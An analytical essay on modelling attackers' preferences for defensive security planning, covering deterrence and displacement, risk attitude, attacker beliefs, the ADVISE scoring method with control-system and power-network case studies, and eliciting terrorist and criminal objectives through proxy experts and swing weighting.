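| 3/7 to 4/7 | Plan B | Plan A | Displacement |
| Above 4/7 | Plan A | Plan A | None |

Whether this helps the defender depends on how much damage each plan does. Suppose she loses 1 if plan B succeeds and 2 if plan A succeeds, and *w* is spread evenly from 0 to 1. The change eliminates plan B attacks but raises her expected loss from about 0.83 (2/7 × 0.5 × 1 + 3/7 × 0.8 × 2) to about 0.91 (4/7 × 0.8 × 2). If she loses 1 under either plan, her expected loss falls from about 0.49 to 0.46. She breaks even when A is 1.25 times as damaging as B. Each deterred attacker then reduces her expected loss by 0.5, and each displaced one increases it by 0.8 × 1.25 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the effects cancel because the two groups are the same size.

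Part of the extra risk on plan B was also wasted, because raising its capture risk from 0.375 to 0.5 changes no attacker's choice. At 0.375, B's ratio of capture risk to chance of success already equals A's, which is enough to make an attacker give up on B.

The defender would do better to add the same 0.3 to the capture risk of plan A, making it 0.9. Attackers now need a *w* above 0.7 to choose A, and those between 4/7 and 0.7 switch to B. Everyone who would have attacked before still does, but with A twice as damaging as B, the expected loss falls from 0.83 to 0.69. Displacement helps the defender when attackers switch to something less harmful. Wang proves that when a defender divides a budget among targets, spending more on one target never makes an attack on it more likely, if spending on the others stays the same. Wang also proves that with a large enough budget, the defender can make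 an attack on almost any target of her choice nearly certain by protecting the others. The defender can therefore direct attackers towards the target she values least.

Morral and Jackson (2009), in *Understanding the Role of Deterrence in Counterterrorism Security*, use "risk transfer" for the harmful case in which successful deterrence at one target increases the hazard at another, which the defender may value highly. This is a particular danger when the attacker and defender weight the attributes differently. Bier and Gutfraind (2019), in *Risk analysis beyond vulnerability and resilience*, illustrate this with airports in ten American urban areas. The defender measures her loss in disrupted departures, but the attacker picks the airport in the most populous area, Los Angeles. If the defender protects O'Hare in Chicago because it has the most departures, she gains nothing.

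The attacker in that example cares only about population. Suppose he also puts some weight on departures, and each attribute is scored from 0 for the lowest of the ten airports to 1 for the highest. As in the original example, the defender can protect only one airport, and the protection is perfect. The figures in brackets are the departures he disrupts, in thousands a year.

| Weight on departures | No protection | O'Hare protected | Los Angeles protected |
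|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.13 | Los Angeles (248) | Los Angeles (248) | LaGuardia (166) |
| 0.13 to 0.22 | Los Angeles (248) | Los Angeles (248) | O'Hare (375) |
| Above 0.22 | O'Hare (375) | Los Angeles (248) | O'Hare (375) |

In the middle row, protecting the attacker's favourite airport shifts his attack to the one whose loss would hurt the defender most, a danger Bier and Gutfraind warn about. A defender who knew only that the attacker cared more about population than departures couldn't tell which row applied, because that is true of the first two rows and much of the third.

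### Deterrence and displacement in practice

Airport metal detectors are the classic case of displacement. *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) used quarterly data from 1968 to 1988 and found that the detectors reduced skyjackings but increased other hostage attacks and assassinations. The model predicts this shift if many hijackers put enough weight on success to prefer a different kind of attack to no attack.

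But displacement doesn't always follow. Hsu, Vásquez and McDowall (2018), in *A Time-Series Analysis of Terrorism*, found no support for the prediction that terrorists would turn to American targets abroad after the United States hardened targets at home following September 2001. The weighted sum is consistent with this result if most of the affected attackers were in the band that stays out, or if they came to believe that capture was now more likely abroad too, but we can't tell from counts of attacks which explanation is right.

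Enders and Sandler also found that some kinds of attack are complements, so that a policy against one reduces another too. A model in which the attacker picks the single best plan can't produce this result, because making plan B worse never makes plan A less attractive than staying out. To explain complements, an analyst has to add something to the model, such as a campaign that combines several kinds of attack.

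A measure can deter some attackers and displace others to another method, and the totals may not show how many did each. *A Framework for Estimating the Value of Deterrence* (John, Dillon and colleagues, 2022) gives an invented example in which an airport introduces sniffer dogs. The annual probability of a bomb attack falls from 5% to 1%, and that of a firearm attack from 5% to 4%. Firearms' share of attacks rises from half to four-fifths, even though firearm attacks become less likely. Some would-be bombers may have switched to guns while a larger number of gunmen gave up, or nobody may have switched.

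The dogs also stop more of the attacks that still take place, and together the two effects save $35.7 million a year in expected damage. John and colleagues recalculate the loss with only the attack probabilities changed and get a saving of $28.2 million from deterrence. When they change only the chances of stopping an attack, the saving is $25.5 million. The two figures add up to more than the total because a deterred attack doesn't also need stopping. They note that estimating deterrence at a real airport would require knowing the attacker's trade-offs, his attitude to risk and his perception of the odds. These are separate quantities, but an error in one can look like an error in another.

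### Attitude to risk

When an attack can only succeed or fail, success scores either 0 or 1, so there is no curve between the scores to represent the attacker's attitude to risk. Weights derived from questions about gambles already include that attitude. It becomes a separate part of the model once an attribute has several levels.

Suppose a thief can choose between a certain haul of 40 and a gamble with equal chances of 100 and nothing, and both options carry a capture risk of 0.2. If his single-attribute utility for loot is a straight line from 0 to 100, the certain haul scores 0.4 and the gamble 0.5, so he gambles. If it is a square-root curve, the certain haul scores 0.63 and the gamble still scores 0.5, so he takes the certain haul. The weight on staying free can't explain the difference between these choices, because the capture risk is the same for both options.

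If the certain haul has a capture risk of only 0.1, the thief with the straight-line utility takes it when his weight on success is below 0.5, while the thief with the curved utility takes it whatever his weights. A defender who sees a man choose the certain haul can't tell whether he fears prison or dislikes gambling with the loot. The distinction matters if she is considering longer prison sentences, which would have more effect on a man who fears prison than on one who wants a reliable haul.

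Analysts can model how much an attacker values an objective separately from his attitude to risk by giving each objective both a weight and a utility curve. *A Graphical Adversarial Risk Analysis Model for Oil and Gas Drilling Cybersecurity* (2014) does this for an attacker who wants to cause financial damage and prefers a smaller certain impact to a gamble on a larger one. He also dislikes the expense of the attack and being identified, but he is indifferent to casualties, which are the defender's main concern.

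*Augmented Probability Simulation Methods for Sequential Games* (2019) models a firm that floods a competitor's servers with traffic to win its customers, and treats the attacker's chance of detection, the cost of detection and its appetite for risk separately. Each attack has on average a 0.2% chance of detection, so thirty attacks carry a risk of about 6%. Detection costs the attacker about 2.43 million on average in legal trouble and lost reputation. An exponent represents its appetite for risk. Better forensics would change the probability and a heavier fine would change the cost, but neither would change the exponent.

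In an ordinary expected-utility model, an attacker who puts more weight on staying free moves to a safer target, but risk attitude can change the pattern of attacks differently. Sinha (2026), in *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures*, models attackers who dislike uncertainty about the conditions they will find. In experiments with data from Lobéké National Park, the more risk-averse attackers spread their attacks over more targets, and the defender did best by redistributing her patrols.

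An example shows why risk-averse attackers spread their attacks across sites. Suppose one site yields a payoff of 1 in wet weather and 0 in dry, another yields the reverse, and both kinds of weather are equally likely. Sinha's main measure values a risky payoff at −(1/θ) times the natural logarithm of the average of e^(−θ × payoff), where a larger θ means more aversion to risk. With θ = 2, either site alone is worth 0.28, but an even split yields 0.5 in any weather and is worth 0.5. This reasoning suits a poacher who sets many snares over a season, but it suits a man planning a single robbery less well, because he can rob only one site and gets 0 or 1 even if he chooses it by tossing a coin.

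### What the attacker believes

The probabilities in the attack rule are the attacker's own, since he acts on the risks he believes he faces. Suppose Ivan and Karl are considering the same attack. Ivan puts twice as much weight on staying free as on success and believes the risk of capture is 0.3. Karl weights the two equally and believes the risk is 0.6. Ivan attacks if P(success) is above 2 × 0.3 = 0.6, and Karl attacks if it is above 1 × 0.6 = 0.6. They make the same decision at every chance of success, so the defender can't tell from this decision alone which man he is facing.

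More observations don't necessarily help, because an attacker who believes every capture risk is half its true value makes the same choices, among any number of plans, as one with accurate beliefs who puts half as much weight on staying free relative to success. In the original choice between A and B, an attacker with *w* = 0.45 who knows the true risks chooses B. If he believes the risks are 0.3 and 0.1 instead of 0.6 and 0.2, plan A is worth 0.745 to him and plan B 0.72, so he chooses A. A defender who knew the attacker's weights exactly but assumed he knew the true risks would wrongly predict B.

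Tsakas (2023), in *Belief identification by proxy*, sets out the general problem, known to decision theorists since the 1960s. Suppose we replace someone's true beliefs with any others that give every event a nonzero probability, then multiply his utility in each event by the true probability divided by the false one. Every expected utility stays the same, so even a complete record of his choices among bets fits both descriptions. Economists usually avoid the problem by assuming that a given prize is worth the same in every event. That assumption is hard to defend for a thief, because money may be worth much less to him in prison.

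If the defender only wants to predict the next attack under unchanged conditions, the confusion is harmless, because both descriptions give the same prediction. It matters when she changes what attackers believe. Suppose she publishes convincing figures showing that the true capture risk is 0.45. Ivan will now attack only if his chance of success is above 0.9, and Karl only if his is above 0.45. If the attack has a 0.7 chance of success, both would have attacked before the announcement, which deters Ivan but not Karl. If it has a 0.5 chance, neither would have attacked before, and the announcement leads Karl to attack.

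Tsakas proposes separating beliefs from utilities by adding a side event that matters to the person only because it is connected with the main one. Suppose a coin toss decides whether detectives or ordinary patrol officers respond to a raid, and the thief cares whether he is caught but not who catches him. The analyst offers him bets on which group responded, payable only if he is caught. A given sum is worth the same to him in prison whoever put him there, so the analyst can infer from the odds he accepts how likely he thinks it is that detectives came, given that he was caught. Bets payable only if he stays free give the same probability for the case where he was not caught.

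If his answers are 0.6 and 0.4, the only beliefs that fit are a capture risk of 0.6 with detectives and 0.4 with patrol officers. The method fails if he thinks both groups are equally likely to catch him, because the bets then contain no information about capture. It also requires the thief to be willing to bet with an analyst. Otherwise, the defender would have to put the questions to someone who knows him.

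## Scoring attack steps by cost, payoff and risk of detection

After each step of breaking into a computer network, such as stealing a password or logging in, an attacker can carry on, try another route or give up. *Model-based Security Metrics using ADversary VIew Security Evaluation (ADVISE)*, by LeMay, Ford and colleagues, sets out a method for predicting these decisions. ADVISE simulates an attacker who scores every step open to him by its cost, payoff and risk of detection, with a weight on each criterion.

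ADVISE's developers wanted to let network designers compare two designs before building either. They took their way of describing attackers from MORDA, a method that the US National Security Agency developed for scoring attacks partly by the attacker's preferences. A MORDA attacker picks a complete attack once, whereas an ADVISE attacker chooses each step after seeing how the last one turned out.

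### The attack graph and the attacker's profile

The analyst starts by drawing an attack execution graph, which links each small step to what it requires and what it yields. A step may yield access to a building or network, knowledge such as a password, or one of the attacker's final goals. The state of the model is whatever the attacker holds at a given moment. Every step has a precondition, a cost, a duration and a set of outcomes, usually success and failure. Each outcome has its own probability, risk of detection and effect on the state.

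*Making Sound Design Decisions Using Quantitative Security Metrics* (Sanders, 2012) gives the example of an attacker entering a company's network through its VPN, the encrypted connection that staff use from outside. The attacker needs internet access and either a password or the skill to exploit the VPN. The attempt takes five hours and costs $1,000. It succeeds with probability 0.9 if he is highly skilled and 0.5 if he isn't, and the risk of detection is 0.01 if it succeeds and 0.2 if it fails. The highly skilled attacker's overall risk of detection is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.029, and the less skilled attacker's is 0.105. So two attackers with identical weights can score the same step differently because one is more likely to fail.

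Every graph also contains a "do nothing" step, which is always available and normally has no cost, no risk of detection and no effect. It corresponds to the thief's option of staying at home.

A separate adversary profile records the attacker's initial access and knowledge, his skills, the monetary value he places on each goal, his three criterion weights, his three single-attribute utilities, and how many steps ahead he can think. The analyst can model a new attacker in the same network by changing only the profile.

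### The attractiveness score

An attacker who looks one step ahead gives each available step a score of

wC × UC(cost) + wP × UP(expected payoff) + wD × UD(probability of detection)

and takes the step with the highest score. The expected payoff is the value of the goals he will hold after the step, averaged over its outcomes. In Sanders's illustration, the weights are 0.7 on cost, 0.2 on payoff and 0.1 on detection. The utilities are straight lines: 1 − *c*/10,000 for a cost of *c* dollars, *p*/10,000 for a payoff of *p* dollars, and 1 − *d* for a detection probability of *d*.

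Suppose this attacker can choose between a cheap, noisy step and an expensive, quiet one with the same payoff. The last column gives the scores for a second attacker, whose weights on cost and detection are swapped.

| Step | Cost | Expected payoff | Detection | Weights 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | Weights 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy | $1,000 | $8,000 | 0.6 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| Quiet | $4,000 | $8,000 | 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.85 |
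| Do nothing | $0 | $0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

For example, the first figure is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.83. The first attacker takes the noisy step and the second takes the quiet one, and each would rather do nothing than take the other's step.

A defender who averaged the two sets of weights would get 0.4 for cost, 0.2 for payoff and 0.4 for risk of detection. An attacker with those weights scores the noisy step at 0.68, the quiet one at 0.76 and doing nothing at 0.80, so the defender would predict no attack, although both real attackers are about to strike. With the weight on payoff fixed at 0.2, an attacker does nothing whenever his weight on cost is between about 0.27 and 0.64, because each step has one bad feature and he will take it only if he gives that feature little weight.

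The weights also imply exchange rates between the criteria, which may surprise the analyst. Cost and payoff both run from $0 to $10,000 here, so weights of 0.7 and 0.2 mean that the first attacker minds spending a dollar 3.5 times as much as he likes gaining one. Certain detection is only as bad for him as spending $1,429. These weights could describe a man who has little cash and expects no punishment, but they seem wrong for most criminals.

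According to the manual for the ADVISE software, Mobius' *ADVISE Atomic Formalism*, the analyst can also lower the score for doing nothing by giving it a cost, which would suit an attacker who is an employee about to lose his access. If waiting costs the first attacker $2,000, doing nothing scores 0.66, and even the quiet step, at 0.67, becomes a better choice.

Utility functions can be curved, so that the same difference in cost matters more at some levels than at others. LeMay and colleagues suggest that an attacker with a small budget may see no difference between costs of $2.01 million and $2.05 million, since he can afford neither, but care a good deal about the difference between $10,000 and $50,000. However, ADVISE averages the payoff first and then applies the curve, whereas expected utility applies the curve to each outcome and then averages.

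The order matters for the thief with the square-root curve, who preferred a certain haul of 40 to an even chance of 100 or nothing. The ADVISE formula takes the square root of the gamble's average score, 0.5, and gets 0.71. The certain haul gets 0.63, so the formula predicts that he will gamble. When cost and detection are equal, an ADVISE attacker always takes the larger average payoff, however sharply the payoff curve bends, so an analyst can't model dislike of risk by bending the curve.

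### Looking several steps ahead

Early steps in an intrusion usually have no payoff, so an attacker who looked only at the next step would rarely begin. In Sanders's two-step example, the first step costs $1,000 and has a 0.9 chance of giving the attacker access he needs, but has no payoff. The second costs $500 and has a 0.8 chance of achieving a goal worth $10,000. Each step has a 0.01 chance of being detected if it succeeds and a 0.1 chance if it fails. Sanders's reported scores fit weights of 0.2 on cost, 0.7 on payoff and 0.1 on detection, with the same straight-line utilities as before.

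If the attacker looks one step ahead, he scores the first step at 0.28 and doing nothing at 0.30, so he does not attack. If he looks two steps ahead, he works backwards from the second step. After a successful first step, the second scores 0.85 and doing nothing scores 0.30, so he will continue. After a failed first step, he will have only one step left and will do nothing. The plan therefore has an expected cost of $1,000 + 0.9 × $500 = $1,450, an expected payoff of 0.9 × 0.8 × $10,000 = $7,200, and a detection risk of about 0.044. Its score of 0.77 is higher than the 0.30 for doing nothing, so he attacks.

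LeMay and colleagues call the structure behind this calculation a state look-ahead tree. It has a branch for each step the attacker might take and each possible outcome of that step. The computer prunes the tree from the far end, keeping only the best choice in each state. If the attacker always has five possible steps with two outcomes each, the tree has 10,000 end points when looking four steps ahead and 100 million when looking eight steps ahead.

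The planning horizon, which is the number of steps the attacker looks ahead, can have the same effect as a weight. An attacker who can't see as far as the first payoff does nothing, because every step towards it has some cost or risk. A defender who sees no attack can't tell whether the attacker fears detection or thinks only two moves ahead. She can also deter him in the model by adding enough harmless steps to push the payoff beyond his horizon, but a real intruder might look further ahead.

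A long planning horizon can lead the attacker to keep delaying. Suppose an attack needs two steps, both certain to succeed, and the attacker looks three steps ahead. Starting now and starting after one idle step have the same cost, payoff and risk. The method breaks ties at random, so he may wait, and he then faces the same choice again. Ford, Keefe and colleagues, in *Implementing the ADVISE Security Modeling Formalism in Möbius*, describe discount factors that reduce the influence of later steps on the score. In Möbius, these are recommended for attackers who keep putting off an attack because something attractive comes later.

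### How the risk of detection builds up

Costs add up along a path, but detection risks are combined by multiplying the chances that each step goes unnoticed. If the first step has a detection risk of 0.1 and the second 0.2, the attacker gets through both unnoticed with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so the risk over the path is 0.28. Adding the two risks would give 0.3, which double-counts the 0.02 chance that the defender notices both steps. Multiplying assumes that the two detections are independent. If a single alarm system watches both steps and tends to miss both or catch both, the true risk could be as low as 0.2.

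Failed attempts add to the risk of detection. A step that fails usually leaves the state unchanged, and an ADVISE attacker in the same state makes the same choice, so he tries again until he succeeds. Suppose a step has a 0.5 chance of success, with no detection risk if it succeeds and a 0.2 risk if it fails. The risk is 0.1 for one attempt, but about 0.17 if he repeats the step until it works. An attacker with a horizon of one step ignores this difference, because the state does not record the risks he has already run.

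Detection doesn't stop the attacker in the simulation. His score includes the probability of detection, but the simulation doesn't randomly determine whether anyone notices him, so he carries on regardless. An analyst who wants an alarm to end the attack has to model it as an outcome, for example one in which the attacker loses his access. The score has no term for capture and no interaction term, so the payoff is worth the same to this attacker whether or not anyone detects him.

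Working backwards through the tree can give the wrong answer because detection risks multiply while costs add. Suppose an attacker has weights of 0.4 on cost, 0.2 on payoff and 0.4 on detection, and his first step carries a detection risk of 0.5. He can then get the same payoff by finishing quickly, which is free but has a detection risk of 0.2, or carefully, which costs $1,500 and has no risk.

Taken alone, the quick finish lowers his score by 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 and the careful one by 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.06, so the computer keeps the careful finish and prunes the quick one. Over the whole path, however, the quick finish raises the detection risk only from 0.5 to 0.6. His score falls by 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 with the quick finish and by 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.06 = 0.26 with the careful one, so the quick finish is better by the model's own formula.

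Sanders traces the fault to a violation of Bellman's principle of optimality, which requires that, at any point in a best plan, the remaining steps are the best plan from that point. The original rule satisfies the principle if the attacker cares only about cost and payoff, or only about detection, but may violate it if he cares about both.

Sanders presents an alternative rule that replaces the detection term with the logarithm of the probability of non-detection. Because logarithms turn multiplication into addition, the natural logarithms of 0.9 and 0.8, about −0.105 and −0.223, add up to the logarithm of 0.72. The quick finish now lowers the attacker's score by 0.4 × 0.223 = 0.089 regardless of what happened earlier, while the careful finish lowers it by 0.06. He therefore prefers the careful finish both in advance and when he reaches that step. This works only if every term is additive,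 so a curved utility for total cost would bring the problem back.

The logarithm makes the calculation consistent but changes the attacker's modelled preferences. If he scores 1 for going unnoticed and 0 otherwise, his expected score is 1 − *d*, the straight line in Sanders's illustration. If cost and payoff are also scored on straight lines, a plan's attractiveness score equals the expected value of an additive utility.

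Scoring detection risk on a curve is inconsistent with the expected-utility axioms. Take an attacker who ignores cost, puts equal weight on payoff and detection, and scores detection as (1 − *d*)², where *d* is the detection risk. A plan with no detection risk and a payoff score of 0.2 totals 0.6, as does a plan with a detection risk of 0.5 and a payoff score of 0.95. If he tosses a coin to choose between them, his detection risk is 0.25 and his average payoff score is 0.575, for a total of about 0.57. He therefore rates the coin toss below either plan, although the axioms require him to value all three equally.

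The logarithm is a curve of this kind, and it is steep at high risks. Raising the risk of detection from 0 to 0.1 lowers the attacker's score by 0.105 times his weight on detection, and raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 lowers the score by 0.693 times that weight. On the straight line, each increase lowers the score by 0.1 times the weight. If detection is certain, the logarithm is minus infinity, so an attacker with even the smallest weight on detection would refuse the step whatever its payoff. Bank robbers don't behave this way, since they go ahead even though they can expect the cashier to notice them.

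The choice of rule matters little at low risks, because the logarithm of 0.99 is almost −0.01, but it does matter for an attacker who has probably given himself away already. If he faces one punishment however often the defender notices him, he has little more to lose, and the straight line reflects this. If he loses something new with each detection, such as another stolen account, he should add the risks. This gives 0.3 for the two-step path, and working backwards remains valid. An analyst can also keep the single punishment and find the best plan by recording in the state the chance that the attacker remains undetected, though the computer then has many more states to search.

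### A control system with and without a buffer network

LeMay and colleagues tested the method on a control system like those used to run distant pumps, pipelines or substations from one control room. The first design puts the server that stores the plant's operating records on the company's office network, while the second puts it in a buffer network between the office and the control equipment. The graph for the first design has 18 attack steps and five goals, and the buffer adds two steps. Five attackers, each looking four steps ahead, had 500 simulated minutes to act.

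| Attacker | Cost | Payoff | Detection | Without buffer | With buffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nation-state | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.59 | Gets the data | Gets the data more slowly |
| Lone hacker | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | Gets the data | Does nothing |
| Terrorist organisation | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.15 | Attacks the control server | No change |
| Disgruntled employee | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 | Gets the data | Lacks the skill |
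| Disgruntled administrator | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 | Gets the data | Gets the data |

The buffer stops the employee but not the administrator, even though they have the same weights, because only the administrator has the technical skill to reach the server in its new position. Starting position also matters. In the first design, the employee reaches the data much faster than the nation-state, because logging on from a desk takes less time than hacking in from the internet. The terrorists are after a different machine, and the buffer isn't on their route to it.

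Only the hacker gives up by choice. According to LeMay and colleagues, the extra steps make doing nothing more attractive to him than attacking. The reason is probably cost rather than fear of detection, since the nation-state puts even more weight on avoiding detection and attacks anyway. The two put the same weight on payoff, but the hacker puts 0.19 more on cost and 0.19 less on detection. If they were otherwise alike, the longer path would have to lower the cost score more than the detection score to deter the hacker alone. However, the nation-state may also attack because it has better skills or values the data more highly.

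### A power network with and without radios

The second case study, which Sanders reports, concerns an electricity distribution network. A recloser is a pole-top circuit breaker that restores power automatically after a brief fault. The designers wanted to know how adding radio links between the substations and the reclosers would change the network's security.

| Attacker | Cost | Payoff | Detection | Goal without radios | Goal with radios |
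|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign government | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Backdoor into the control network | Same |
| Hacker | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | Backdoor into the control network | System-wide disruption |
| Hostile organisation | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.2 | System-wide damage and disruption | Same |
| Insider engineer | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | Local and system-wide damage and disruption | System-wide disruption |
| Insider operator | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | Minor damage and disruption | The same, and system-wide disruption |
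| Insider technician | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | Minor damage and disruption | Same |

The radios give the hacker a new opportunity, and he switches from planting a backdoor to cutting off customers across the system. The foreign government doesn't change its attack. One possible explanation is that it puts no weight on cost, so a cheaper route would attract the hacker but not the government. A difference in skills or in the value of the goals would explain the result equally well. Sanders describes the foreign government as risk-averse, but the model represents this only as a high weight on detection and has no curve for attitude to risk.

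The three insiders again share one set of weights but act differently. With the radios in place, the operator can disrupt the whole system, while the technician still can't or doesn't want to. So in both studies, the method's clearest results come from what attackers can do. Most of the steps they attempted took about 1.1 tries on average, as expected for steps with roughly a 0.9 chance of success, and none averaged more than 2.21.

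*Adversary-driven state-based system security evaluation* (Lemay, 2012), the dissertation in which Lemay developed the method, presents its two case studies as demonstrations that the method is feasible. Neither of the studies described here involved real intruders, and the analysts supplied the weights. Each attacker had a single set of weights, so a designer can't tell from the results how far the hacker's weight on cost would have to fall before the buffer network stopped deterring him.

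The software makes that question fairly easy to answer, because an analyst can enter a weight as a variable and run the model for a series of values. Ford and colleagues also describe a method that avoids running thousands of simulated attacks. Except when options tie, the attacker's choice in each state is fixed and only the outcomes are random. The states therefore form a Markov chain, in which the probability of each next state depends only on the present one. Standard methods then give the probability that the attacker reaches a goal.

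Drawing the attack graph takes more work than changing a weight. A later tool called ADVISE Meta generates the graph from a model of the system and a library of components and attacks, but the user still has to decide what the adversary wants. Mobius' *ADVISE Meta Alpha Tutorial* has the user set up one adversary and then two versions of the network, one with weak firewalls and one with strong.

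## Eliciting weights from experts who stand in for the adversary

The analysts who built the ADVISE case studies chose the attackers' weights themselves. The alternative is to ask a proxy expert, whom John and Rosoff also call an "adversary values expert". This approach suits any rival who won't cooperate, including a competing company or an opposing sports team.

### From a list of attacks to a set of probabilities

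Suppose a company wants to predict what a gang of warehouse robbers will do, and hires a retired detective who spent years investigating them. Under John and Rosoff's procedure, the detective first lists the gang's options, which may differ in method, target or timing. She adds the outside events that could affect a raid, such as whether the gang can get a van. She then states the gang's objectives, separates the ends from the means, and builds a scale to measure each end.

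Once the scales are fixed, an analyst asks the expert about the gang's trade-offs, to get the weights, and about its attitude to risk. For example, he may ask what guaranteed haul the gang would accept in place of an even chance of 100 or nothing. If she says 30, a haul of 30 has a utility of 0.5, and the analyst draws a curve through that point. Finally, she scores every option on every scale, giving a distribution instead of a single figure where she is unsure.

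Capture can enter this procedure as an outside event and as an objective. John and Rosoff list interdiction, meaning that the authorities stop the attack, among the outside events. If capture appears only there, an arrest matters to the modelled gang only because it prevents success, and staying free has zero weight. For staying free to have its own weight, the detective also has to name it as an objective.

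The last step is a simulation. In the earlier example, plan A has a 0.8 chance of success and a 0.6 risk of capture, while plan B has a 0.5 chance of success and a 0.2 risk of capture. An attacker with an additive utility prefers A if his weight on success is above 4/7. The detective thinks the gang's weight is between 0.4 and 0.7 and can't narrow it further. If the computer draws weights evenly from that range, the gang chooses plan B in 57% of the draws and plan A in 43%. An analyst who used only the detective's middle value, 0.55, would have predicted plan B every time.

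In a full model, the computer also samples the utility curves and the scores. Sri Bhashyam and Montibeller report that Rosoff and John's 2009 model produced both a probability and a risk profile for each attack.

### Whether avoiding capture is an end or a means

An analyst can separate ends from means by repeatedly asking why something matters. The gang wants a van to move the goods, and it wants to move the goods for the money. The van is a means, so it gets no weight of its own. Its value is already included in the value of the money, and the detective would count it twice if she weighted both.

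Gregory Keeney (not the Keeney who questioned the nurse) and von Winterfeldt applied this way of thinking to al-Qaeda in *Identifying and Structuring the Objectives of Terrorists* (2010). They could not interview the group's leaders, so they drew its objectives from its writings and spoken statements. They sorted these into strategic objectives, fundamental objectives and means, and linked them in a network that shows which objectives serve which, but they did not assign weights.

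Staying free could be a means or an end. It is a means if the detective says the robbers avoid prison because it would stop them from robbing, and an end if she says they hate prison itself. She can test her answer by imagining that the gang will retire after its next raid. Robbers who value freedom only as a means would not care whether the police caught them after that raid.

A group that sends other people to carry out its attacks may well value their freedom as a means to more attacks. Suppose the group values only successful attacks, and a member who stays free will carry out two more successful attacks on average. Measured in successful attacks, the four outcomes are then worth 0 if he fails and gets caught, 1 if he succeeds and gets caught, 2 if he fails and stays free, and 3 if he succeeds and stays free. Dividing by 3 gives kS = 1/3 and kF = 2/3.

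If replacing him would lose the group a quarter of the value of a successful attack, the four values become 0, 1, 0.25 and 1.25, so kS is 0.8 and kF is 0.2. If the group plans no further attacks and he knows no secrets, kF is 0. The group's weight on his freedom therefore depends on how easily it recruits. The length of his sentence matters to the group only for as long as it would have used him, though he may see every extra year as a loss.

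An expert standing in for the adversary has to know whose preferences she is describing. Sri Bhashyam and Montibeller distinguish between a sponsoring state, an organisation, a cell, suicidal individual attackers and non-suicidal ones. Most models describe the organisation, but Sri Bhashyam and Montibeller point out that an individual can still change his mind and refuse.

Suppose the leader puts a weight of 0.8 on success, and the man he wants to send puts 0.4 on it. The leader values plan A at 0.72 and plan B at 0.56, so he prefers plan A. The other man values plan A at 0.56 and staying out at 0.60, so he refuses. He would accept plan B, which he values at 0.68, and the leader would rather have plan B than nothing. A proxy who knew only the leader's weights would wrongly predict plan A.

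In *Identifying and Structuring the Objectives of the Islamic State of Iraq*, Siebert, von Winterfeldt and John (2015) listed separate objectives for the leaders of ISIL, also known as Islamic State, and for its followers. The leaders had four strategic objectives: to establish a caliphate in Iraq and the Levant, to govern it, to spread Islam and Sharia law worldwide, and to restore the power of Sunni Islam. The followers wanted humanitarian, religious and personal fulfilment.

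None of the leaders' four objectives concerns the safety of the people who carry out attacks. But according to *Die Ziele des Islamischen Staats*, Universität Bayreuth's press release on the study, the leaders wanted more fighters as a way to establish the caliphate. An arrest leaves them with one fewer fighter, so avoiding capture is also a means to that end.

Siebert and colleagues found that the leaders' and followers' objectives were closely aligned, though the followers' personal aims were a partial exception. Some of these aims, such as belonging to a brotherhood of fighters, suited the leaders well. But followers also hoped for power, a better standard of living and more self-respect, and according to the press release, ISIL often disappointed these hopes. Some young men from Western countries went home disillusioned. If a follower with such hopes is imprisoned, he loses more than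 his leaders do.

The gap is probably widest in small attacks by people the group has hardly invested in. The group loses little if the police catch such an attacker afterwards, but he loses as much as anyone else would. *Comparative Analysis of Terrorists' Objectives Hierarchies*, which covers al-Qaeda, ISIL and Hezbollah, notes that the first two had begun to support small-scale attacks in the West.

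Attackers' behaviour doesn't settle how much weight they give to avoiding capture. *Terrorist Decision Making in the Context of Risk, Attack Planning* reports that terrorists of many ideologies and types of organisation consider security and risk continuously. CREST, a British research centre on security threats, adds that the amount of planning may depend on what attackers think the police are doing. But an attacker who takes care to avoid arrest before an attack may only want the attack to succeed. Precautions for escaping afterwards are better evidence that he values his freedom, though he may want it so that he can attack again.

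### The gamble question

The analyst can find kS by putting the gamble that defined it to the detective. She compares two prospects from the gang's point of view:

- The gang certainly succeeds and certainly gets caught.
- With probability *p* it succeeds and stays free, and otherwise it fails and gets caught.

The expert says the gang would take the gamble at *p* = 0.9 and the certain outcome at *p* = 0.1. The analyst then tries values in between. The expert still chooses the gamble at 0.7 and the certain outcome at 0.3, but can't decide at 0.5. On the scale from 0 to 1, the gamble has an expected utility of *p* and the certain outcome has a utility of kS, so kS is 0.5.

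If she replaces the certain outcome with failing and staying free, and is undecided at 0.3, then kF is 0.3. The two weights sum to 0.8, leaving an interaction term of 0.2. If she says that kS could be anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6, the analyst can use that range in the simulation.

These questions don't assume that utility is additive, but they are odd to answer. The detective has seen the gang choose between warehouses, but never between a guaranteed arrest and a lottery. She may also give her own view instead of the gang's, since a career of sending people to prison may have left her with firm ideas about how bad prison is.

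### Swing weighting

Swing weighting avoids the lottery. The analyst describes an attack that is certain to fail and end in capture, then asks the detective which attribute the gang would most want to change from worst to best. She chooses success and gives that change 100 points. She gives the change from certain capture to certain freedom 60 points. Dividing by the total gives weights of 100/160 = 0.625 for success and 60/160 = 0.375 for avoiding capture.

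Edwards and Barron (1994) devised two quick procedures in *SMARTS and SMARTER*, and one of them, SMARTS, uses swings of this kind. The British government guide *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* treats swing weighting as the critical element of the whole approach.

The detective judges both improvements from the same starting point, where the adversary fails and is caught. Changing only failure to success gives an outcome that scores kS, and changing only capture to freedom gives one that scores kF. Her points therefore give the ratio of kS to kF, here 5 to 3, but not their sum. Scaling the weights to add up to 1 sets the interaction term to zero, though nobody has checked that it is.

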